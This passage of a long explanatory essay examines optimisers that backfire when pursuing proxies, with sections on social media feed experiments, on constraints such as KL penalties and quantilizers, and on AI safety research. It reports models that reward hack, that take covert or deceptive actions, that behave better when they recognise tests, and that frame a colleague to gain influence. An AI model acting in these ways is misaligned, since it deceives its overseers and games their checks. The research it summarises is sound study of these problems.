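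Anthropic got better results by telling the model, in its instructions for the coding training, that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. This technique, known as inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, but it does not stop the reward hacking itself. Anthropic suggests that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding a model for cheating that it treats as forbidden may also strengthen the rest of that character. On this explanation, permission to cheat breaks the association.

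Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models and reported mixed results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models often learned to cheat but showed wider misconduct inconsistently. Much of that misconduct came from a single test, in which a model could gain influence by framing a colleague. The researchers also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

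Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did find a benefit from inoculation prompting. They trained the model Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with faulty tests and, as before, cheating led to wider misconduct. With inoculation prompting, the misconduct stayed close to the level in models that had never learned to cheat.

The researchers then tried to protect the model before the coding training, so that it would need no special instructions during that training. They trained it on about 56,000 documents they had generated, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model expressed this view consistently, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't seen the documents. On a combined measure of misconduct from 0 to 1, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55,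 while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

The documents were meant to prevent misconduct, but training with them led to more of it than the same training without them. The four highest scores were all in the group trained with the documents, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times if the documents had made no difference. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were meant to weaken the model's association between cheating and misconduct, strengthened it instead. On one test, some of the increase appeared before the model had learned to cheat, but the result held when they left that test out. The experiment covered only one model and one set of coding problems, so other models or better documents might give a different result.

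Inoculation prompting may also hide some misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with instructions stating that the errors were intentional. The model later behaved well under ordinary instructions, but when the researchers brought back the training instructions, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (for example, harmful or deceptive).

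They found the same pattern when they mixed good examples in with the bad ones. GPT-4o trained on data containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but 22.3% of requests that resembled the coding examples. These experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning. Anthropic also measured its 75–90% reduction without the special instructions, so the figure may not apply when a model's work closely resembles its training.

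### Training against covert action

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had more success in training a fault away. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of written principles against covert actions before acting, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They defined a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

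The researchers compared the models before and after this training in more than 180 simulated situations that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction in each case, though a few serious failures remained.

However, the models also became better at recognising tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide the misconduct rather than stop it.

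Test recognition alone could explain the fall in o3's rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% only if o3 recognised roughly 97% or more of the tests. This assumes that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test. If it recognised fewer, some of the improvement must have come from a real change in behaviour. It may still have recognised nearly all of them, especially since a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

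OpenAI also tested for deception in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, such as those where a model claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. The training reduced the deception rate from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller proportional drop than in the simulations. One possible explanation is that the models found realistic conversations harder to recognise as tests, but OpenAI measured the two kinds of behaviour differently and does not fully understand the gap.

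## How far can each kind of evidence settle the question?

OpenAI had versions of o3 from before and after its training, so it could give both the same tests. Researchers who study a system that affects a whole society can't make that comparison. They can't observe a United States in which Facebook never ranked its feed, for example, so they have to estimate the baseline indirectly. Every method of doing so can miss a real increase in the problem or suggest one that never happened.

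### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish about backfire | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | How a backfire might come about | Whether the story is true, and how bad the problem would have been anyway |
| Internal documents | What a company wanted, what it changed and what worried its staff | Anything that nobody measured, wrote down or leaked |
| Audits | What a system shows its users | Whether it changes those users |
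| Randomised experiments | The effect on participants, compared with a control group | Effects that also reach the control group, or that take longer than the experiment |
| Simulations | That a set of rules is enough to produce a backfire | Whether real people follow those rules |
| Theorems | That a backfire must follow from certain assumptions, or can't | Whether the assumptions hold |

In an audit, outsiders record what a system does, as Milli and colleagues did when they compared Twitter's two feeds. An audit can settle the question if the problem the system is meant to reduce is the content itself, but not if the problem is loneliness or polarisation.

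Internal documents are often the best evidence of a system's purpose, but leaks tend to be incomplete. Around the 2020 election, Facebook made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to its feed. A leaked congressional memo describes 12 of them, according to Jackson (2024), who helped to write it, in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. One reduced the reach of posts that might be hate speech or incitement in proportion to the software's confidence, so a post it was 30% sure about lost 30% of its distribution. Internal messages suggest that this worked very well, but nobody can work out the combined effect of all 63 changes from these 12.

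### Interference between users

A control group is a good baseline only if treating some people doesn't affect the others. When it does, statisticians call this interference. It is hard to avoid on a social network because users write most of what other users read.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 posts on a platform are hostile. The company introduces a ranking that rewards replies, so people learn to write provocative posts, and the number of hostile posts rises to 20 in every 100. The ranking also demotes some of the worst, so only 16 of every 100 posts users see are hostile. Researchers then give a chronological feed to 1% of users, who see 20 hostile posts in every 100 because everyone else is still writing for the ranked feed. In the experiment, ranking appears to reduce the hostile posts users see from 20 to 16, when it has raised them from 10 to 16. Recruiting more people wouldn't help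 much unless the experiment grew large enough to change what people write.

In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) compare experiments that assign feeds to individual users with an experiment on a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. Either way, the treated and control substations look alike, and the researchers might conclude that demand is unrelated to blackouts. The remedy is to assign whole networks of friends and family to the same feed. In 2025, Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no social media experiment that had done this.

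Some experiments have measured part of the process. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, which made the text they saw 73% less toxic on average. This group spent 9% less time on Facebook and more time on other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

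The drop in engagement shows why a system that ranks by engagement might promote toxic posts, but not that any platform's system does. The change in what people wrote is direct evidence of interference. If everyone had used the extension, posts would probably have been less toxic before it hid any of them, so the experiment may understate the filter's effect across a whole platform.

Interference may also explain a result from a later version of the experiment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, while hiding random posts had no effect. If a company introduced such a filter to protect its users' mental health, the filter would have backfired. Users with the filter also became lonelier, and the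 harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers suggest that the filter cut people off from what those around them were arguing about. Everyone else could still see those arguments. A filter for the whole platform might not have the same effect, because users would be missing less of what others were discussing.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

Economists often measure a product's value to people by asking how much they would need to be paid to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues show how interference can make this measure misleading. Under three conditions, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students' answers could determine whether they were paid to quit, so they had a reason to answer honestly.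 The table gives averages for current users.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if other participating students are also paid to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students, including themselves, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for this | 60% | 46% |

These answers are consistent if being left out is worse than taking part. If the well-being of a student with the average TikTok values is $0 when nobody uses the app, it is −$24 when everyone uses it, including her, and −$79 when everyone except her uses it. She would therefore need to be paid $55 to quit alone, but would pay $24 for the app to disappear. A company that looked only at the $55 would conclude that it was making her life better.

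When asked about map apps, people needed payment to give them up even if everyone else was going to lose access too, so the students did not simply dislike technology.

These results warrant caution, partly because only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey thought this had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so the doubt may have made the results less negative. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, although 60% would pay for a shared four-week break.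 A break is a smaller commitment than abolition, so the 60% shouldn't be read as the share who want TikTok gone.

The experiment compares having a platform with not having it, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the ranking. But it does show that what people choose individually can be a poor guide to what they would choose together. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a study of the proposed American ban on TikTok, found a related effect. People valued other social apps much more when everyone was leaving TikTok than when only one person left.

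### Removing a system after years of use

In many experiments, researchers take a system away from people who have used it for years and treat the result as the reverse of introducing it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the language-learning app Duolingo to illustrate the flaw in this reasoning. If long-time users stop for a week, they will be about as fluent as before, but this doesn't mean the app taught them nothing.

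Suppose a feed raises people's hostility towards the other party from 40 to 50 on a 100-point scale over five years, and their hostility falls by half a point a month once they stop using it. A three-month experiment would find an effect of 1.5 points, although the feed had added 10, and a small experiment might not detect even that. In practice, this would look like the asymmetry that Gauthier and colleagues found on X, where switching the algorithm on changed people's views but switching it off did not.

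Removing the system can also give misleading results. Smokers who quit are often irritable and gain weight in the first two weeks, so a short trial of quitting could make smoking look beneficial.

Researchers can instead study what happened when a system first arrived. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues cite estimates that Facebook's spread across American campuses between 2004 and 2006 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and that deactivating it for four weeks in 2018 improved people's well-being by 0.09. The similar sizes don't show that leaving Facebook undoes the effect of joining it, because the two studies measured different outcomes in different people, and Facebook had changed a great deal in between.

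Studies of a system's arrival avoid the problem of long use and can capture some effects on whole communities. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, such studies have fairly consistently linked the spread of the internet and social media to more hate crime, less trust and greater polarisation. But nobody assigned the arrival dates at random. If a network reached richer towns first, for example, researchers could mistake the effects of wealth for effects of the network.

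### The baseline is also a design

A chronological feed still uses an algorithm, and it favours accounts that post more often. An account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as much space as one that posts once a day. A chronological feed is also the wrong baseline for Facebook's 2018 change, which replaced one ranked feed with another.

A ranked feed can also change partway through a study, which caused a dispute over Meta's 2020 experiments. Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's ranked and chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta's emergency "break glass" measures had altered the ranked feed during the experiment. Using separate data from Meta, they found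 that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain nearly half of the gap between the two feeds. If the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content, the ranked feed had 59. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, which is 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41% less. The measures' share of the gap might be smaller, because the election came almost six weeks into the experiment, or larger, if a surge of false claims after the vote hid part of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

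In their reply, summarised by Beckwith (2024) in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, Guess and colleagues accepted that the ranked feed had changed during their experiment. They said this might limit how far the results apply elsewhere but did not make them invalid, and they agreed that readers should not extend the results to other versions of the algorithm.

This is a fair defence of the experiment as a comparison of the two feeds people had that autumn. But the claim that Facebook's ranking increases misinformation is mostly about its ordinary ranking, so the experiment can't settle it. Even the emergency ranking soon changed. Jackson reports that Facebook withdrew a measure against claims of voter fraud on 30 November and others in early December, then restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January.

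The academics had negotiated terms that, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, let Meta reject their designs only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and barred it from censoring their findings. But Meta still controlled the feed they used as their control condition.

### What simulated users can prove

A simulation can avoid all three difficulties, though its users aren't real. Researchers can change the feed for everyone at once, start with users who have never seen it, and compare as many baselines as they like.

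Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 users simulated with a language model. Each user had a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey, and could post about the news, repost other users' posts and follow other users. After 10,000 steps, the top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts had received 90% of the reposts. Users mostly followed people from their own party. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

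Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. They suggest that reposts are responsible, because people repost what provokes them, and each repost introduces the original post's author to potential followers. However, half of each user's timeline was posts from strangers, which the software selected by how often others had reposted them, a simple form of engagement-based ranking.

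The chronological version is a better test because it showed the strangers' posts in order of time. Inequality in followers, measured on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same number) to 1 (one person has them all), fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so much of the concentration had come from the ranking. But the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger, and users still mainly followed their own side. If the chronological feed had been meant to reduce the influence of extreme users, it would have backfired in the simulation.

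The simulation proves that a platform with these rules and these users can produce such patterns without ranking strangers' posts by popularity, but it can't show that real platforms produce them the same way. For example, the language model may have learned how partisans behave online from exaggerated accounts of them. Two other models produced similar patterns, but they could share the same bias. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point for further research.

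Researchers can check simulated users against real ones. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave feeds of real tweets to 13,835 simulated users. Adding two news posts to each feed of 40 raised news posts' share of users' actions from 1.1% to 7.6%, and placing them near the top raised it to 40.8%. An earlier experiment with people found that adding news produced a similar increase in attention to it, relative to the amount added. But that experiment measured how much news people watched, not likes or comments, and the comparison did not cover the much larger effect of placing posts near the top. Li and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

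Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example of how different methods can work together. Experiments had found that people were less likely to share misleading posts when fact-checking notes written by users were added to them. Researchers put this effect into a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 election. The model predicted that the notes would barely reduce how many people saw false claims, because popular accounts spread the claims widely before any note appeared. Later observations of the platform confirmed that the notes came too late, so the experiments alone would have made the system seem much more useful than it was.

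### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

Published cases can exaggerate how often optimisers backfire, because cobras, rat farms and a flattering chatbot are more interesting to write about than a scheduling program that slightly reduces falls. Suppose organisations introduce 1,000 optimisers, of which 20 backfire. If writers report half of the backfires but only 1% of the other cases, they will publish about 10 of each. Backfires will then make up about half of the published cases, although the true rate is 2%.

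Some backfires also go unreported because the proxy kept improving and nobody checked the problem itself. A list of known cases could therefore miss some backfires and still make them look far more common than they are. Estimating the rate would require a list of systems made before their results were known, with a baseline for each. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin came closer to this by assessing a whole carbon-credit scheme instead of only its most notorious plants, but no such list exists for optimisers in general.

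## Which constraints prevent the harm, and what do they cost?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model, the optimiser can run indefinitely and cut the features its proxy omits to their lower bounds. In practice, an operator can limit those cuts, stop the optimiser early, keep it close to behaviour that people already trust, or make it choose less greedily. These constraints can prevent the harm, but they all require some knowledge of what the proxy leaves out or gets wrong.

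### A floor under beauty

In the two-feature example, an optimiser that started with 3 each of happiness and beauty and maximised happiness alone ended with no beauty, and the true goal (their sum) fell. If the operator requires beauty to stay at 2 or above, the optimiser ends with 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, which uses all the resources (2^4 + 2^2 = 20). The true goal ends at 6, where it started, so this floor prevents the loss but produces no gain.

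| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | Final true goal (6 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Any floor between 2 and 4 prevents a loss, but a higher floor would cause one by reducing happiness by more than the extra beauty is worth.

The floor of 3 keeps beauty at its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works more generally. If the system holds every omitted feature constant, and the other features count the same in the proxy as in the true goal, any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in the true goal.

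Enforcing a floor on beauty requires measuring it, but the operator left beauty out of the proxy because it was hard to measure. If the measurements are one unit too high, a floor of 2 lets beauty fall to 1, and the true goal ends at 5.17, below its start. The operator also has to know which features need floors, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the full list to be long and partly unknown.

### Knowing when to stop

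Stopping early would also have prevented the loss, if the operator had known when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that doesn't require observing the true goal.

A system's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. Every possible behaviour is a point inside a region with flat walls, and every reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a wall. The point then slides along the wall, turning further from the proxy's direction each time it meets another wall. The true reward starts to fall once the path is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction.

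The operator doesn't know that direction, but may be confident that it is within some angle θ of the proxy's. The rule follows in four steps:

1. If the path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, each unit of distance raises the proxy by cos φ times as much as moving straight towards it would.
2. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is a further θ away, so the path is at an angle of φ + θ to it.
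3. The true reward can't be falling if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ being greater than sin θ.
4. The operator should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its initial rate.

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy is rising at half its initial rate. If θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate is about a sixth of its initial value.

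Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early gave up an average of 10–44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if most would still be rising.

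The operator also has to estimate how often the system takes each action in each situation, which can take a lot of resources in a large environment. If the operator sets θ too low, the rule may allow as much damage as having no rule.

Neth suggests a weaker version called "chill optimization", which requires knowing only whether the true goal is rising or falling. The operator stops when the true goal starts to fall, looks for a better proxy and tries again. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the true goal may fall from the first step. The effects of optimising may also take time to appear. In the two-feature example, if the operator notices the fall only when happiness reaches 4.2, beauty has already dropped to 0.7 and the true goal to 4.9.

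Somebody also has to be willing to stop using a failing proxy. Neth mentions that there may be legal or institutional reasons to continue. Facebook's reluctance to accept a large drop in its score for meaningful social interactions may be an example.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

When developers tune a language model with a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this training. The training maximises

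expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model's errors are small for answers like those the original model would give.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that penalising a system for moving away from its original behaviour (a KL penalty) can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. The system can then get a very high average score from a few answers with enormous errors.

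Suppose the original model has a 1/t³ chance of giving an answer that the proxy overrates by at least t points. The new model behaves the same way, except that it gives such answers with probability 10/t, which raises the average proxy score by about 10 points or more. If t is 1,000, the new model gives these answers one time in 100 instead of one in a billion, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If t is a million, it gives them one time in 100,000 and the divergence is only about 0.0003, so the KL penalty almost disappears while the gain of about 10 points remains.

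Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes unless the rare answers are extremely good or bad. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but it means the training achieved nothing, not that it made the answers worse.

If the chance of such an answer were e^(−t) instead, gaining the same 10 points would require a divergence of about 10, however rare the answers were. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed like this and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

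They examined two openly available reward models, which mostly appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If 1% of responses used the best text they found, the average score would rise by only about 0.02 points, at a divergence of about 13. But the models were small, and the search could not cover every possible text. The researchers also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. A dependence between the two may explain why the gold reward fell in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

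Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed two changes to the penalty. The first replaces KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which penalises a large increase in a rare behaviour much more heavily. In the example above, the χ² divergence rises from about 100,000 when t is 1,000 to about 100 million when t is a million, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

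The second constraint is to compare the situations a system reaches, as well as its actions, with those of a reference policy. In one simulation, a system gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and its proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Such a system could give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time, yet leave patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual glucose levels would detect this.

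Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and G the gain in the proxy. If gains are measured in standard deviations under that policy, the true gain is at least

(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the true reward may have fallen by up to a quarter of a standard deviation.

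The table shows the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
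| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, all four systems did worse than the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars were meant to shorten journeys but were optimised for average speed. They blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

The χ² penalty prevented the harm in every case. In the traffic and insulin simulations, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%. These figures are for whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward, which a real operator couldn't observe. The theory recommends a strength, but calculating it requires knowing r.

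### Choosing at random from the best options

A quantilizer is a system that picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it starts from a reference distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It then ranks the actions by the proxy and picks from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

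Suppose each action may have a hidden cost that the proxy misses. Taylor's bound on this cost has a short proof:

1. Under the reference distribution, the top actions have a total probability of q. The quantilizer never picks anything else, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1.
2. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
3. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. If no cost is negative, this sum can be at most 1/q times what it was under the reference distribution.

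Suppose the care home's manager would be equally likely to draw up any of 1,000 rotas. The software's predictions for these rotas are spread evenly between 50 and 150 falls a year. The rota with the fewest predicted falls would cause another 100 falls that nobody records.

| Method of choosing | Predicted falls | Expected unrecorded falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rota at random | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
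| Top 10% at random | 55 | 1 | 56 |
| Top 1% at random | 50.5 | 10 | 60.5 |
| Best prediction | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Always choosing the option with the best predicted result increases the number of falls, while choosing from the top tenth of options nearly halves it. Choosing from a smaller fraction, q, improves the predicted result slightly but increases the hidden harm tenfold.

The bound offers little protection if the reference distribution is already dangerous. If ordinary rotas caused an average of 10 unrecorded falls, choosing from the top tenth could raise that average to as much as 100. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One problem is that the factor of 1/q compounds. If the software picks from the top tenth every day for a week, some sequences of rotas become ten million times as likely as they were under the reference distribution.

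Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also depends on the proxy not underrating actions too much. If the rotas predicted to perform worst have large hidden benefits, choosing from the top tenth loses those benefits. If these benefits could be arbitrarily large, only copying the reference distribution exactly guarantees a minimum level of performance.

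Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recordings of people playing. In all three, the quantilizers did better than systems that fully optimised the proxy. But only one quantilizer, in the game of controlling a hopping robot, clearly did better than a system that imitated all the recordings. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These were approximate quantilizers, trained on a limited number of recordings, so the theoretical guarantee did not strictly apply.

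### Several proxies, or a series of them

Another approach is to change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as how much the true goal gains per unit of resources spent on that feature. When there are 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, a small amount of resources adds four times as much to the true goal if spent on beauty rather than happiness, so the operator should add beauty to the proxy.

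A system can provably reach the best possible state if its proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features and it holds all other features constant. The proof assumes a compactness condition and further conditions on the shapes of the true goal and the costs.

Neth objects that this requires the operator to be able to measure every feature, since any of them might need to enter the proxy. Calculating sensitivity also requires measuring the true goal, and an operator who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Holding the other features constant is difficult if nobody can measure them. Neth still accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent harm.

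An operator can also require a system to do well on several proxies at once, which makes it harder to exploit a flaw in any one of them. But Neth points out that the proxies may all omit the same thing. Even if the care home combined its accident book with hospital admissions and walking time, the software would still cut the time staff spend chatting with residents, because none of these proxies measures it.

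### When the constraint becomes the proxy

A constraint on something hard to measure needs a proxy, and the optimiser can exploit that proxy too. Suppose the care home enforces its twenty-minute walking rule with motion sensors in the corridors, which also count residents in wheelchairs. If pushing a wheelchair takes less staff time than helping someone walk, the optimiser will meet the rule with wheelchairs and use the time saved to prevent falls. Recorded walking stays at twenty minutes while actual walking drops to its minimum. Similarly, the insulin system could satisfy a constraint by staying close to the reference policy's actions while the patients' health got worse.

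Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. This can still help, because it is easier to decide that residents should walk for at least twenty minutes than to decide how many falls each minute of walking is worth.

### What a tight constraint gives up

A constraint can also do more harm than it prevents. In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward did not fall, so early stopping had nothing to prevent and any reward it gave up was lost for no benefit. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the proxy reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but a share-trading system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

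Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an operator assumes nothing about a system except that it will raise the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero. Otherwise, the system might destroy a huge amount of some feature the proxy omits, for a tiny gain on the proxy, before anyone could intervene.

Whether a tight constraint is worthwhile depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Suppose an unconstrained system gains 10 points four times out of five and does harm the fifth time, while a constrained one always gains 6. The constraint is worthwhile on average only if the harm exceeds 10 points.

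On real feeds, the changes that Brady's team and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested cost users little or no enjoyment.

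## Does the danger grow as optimisers become more capable?

A constraint that costs more than it saves today may become worthwhile if optimisers do more harm as they improve. The argument that they will starts from cases like the flattering chatbot and ends, in its most pessimistic versions, with people permanently losing control of their future. It has four premises:

1. Many of the things people care about are hard to measure, so optimisers pursue proxies for them.
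2. More capable optimisers find more extreme ways to raise a proxy.
3. Companies and governments will hand these systems more and more decisions.
4. The resulting errors may become hard to notice or reverse.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. If the third is true and the second false, for example, AI systems will run much of the economy and mostly do what people want.

### Goals that are hard to measure

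In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) contrasts pairs of goals that sound alike. Reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading somebody is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true. Trial and error works well for the more measurable goals because every attempt quickly produces a result. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we achieve these goals and how well we achieve the harder-to-measure ones, since a program can try a huge number of strategies.

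Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who are much less pessimistic, offer some support for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

But people can also improve their measures. Police departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning they have concluded it didn't happen, but they can't do this with other violent crimes. Eckhouse used that difference to look for manipulation in crime statistics. Christiano accepts that improving measures will work for a while, but expects the work to become too complex for people. They would then automate it, and the automated system would need an easily measured goal of its own.

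Learning goals from people's choices doesn't fully solve this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a standard method of learning from choices treats all the benefits Alice expects from vegetables as value in the vegetables themselves. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount. Asking Alice for her reasons might help, so the proof doesn't rule out a better method that could learn what she wants.

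### How greater capability changes behaviour

Stuart Russell has argued that when an objective depends on only some variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features is a version of this claim. A weak optimiser may do little damage because it can't push the omitted variables very far.

A gradual increase in capability can also cause a sudden change in behaviour, by changing which method of improving the proxy is cheapest. Suppose a police force wants fewer reported crimes. Preventing a crime costs $1,000. Discouraging a victim from reporting one costs $2,000 at first, but new software cuts that cost by 10% a year. After six years it costs $1,063, so prevention is still cheaper, and fewer reports do mean less crime. After seven years it costs $957, and a force that cares only about the figures will switch. If it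 also stops paying for prevention, there could be more crime than before it had the software.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs on nine flawed proxies in four small simulations. They made the programs' neural networks up to 100 or 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly.

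In one setting, a traffic simulation like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, smaller networks let their cars join the highway, and only the larger ones blocked the slip road to raise the average speed.

The kind of flaw in the proxy seemed to matter. Only one of the four proxies that measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights led to a fall in the true reward, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong things or covered only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theorems about omitted features.

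Greater capability helped in one of the nine cases. In the video game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a program for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more. These programs were tiny compared with today's AI models, so the experiment is mainly useful as early evidence that sudden failures are possible.

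### A theorem about catastrophe

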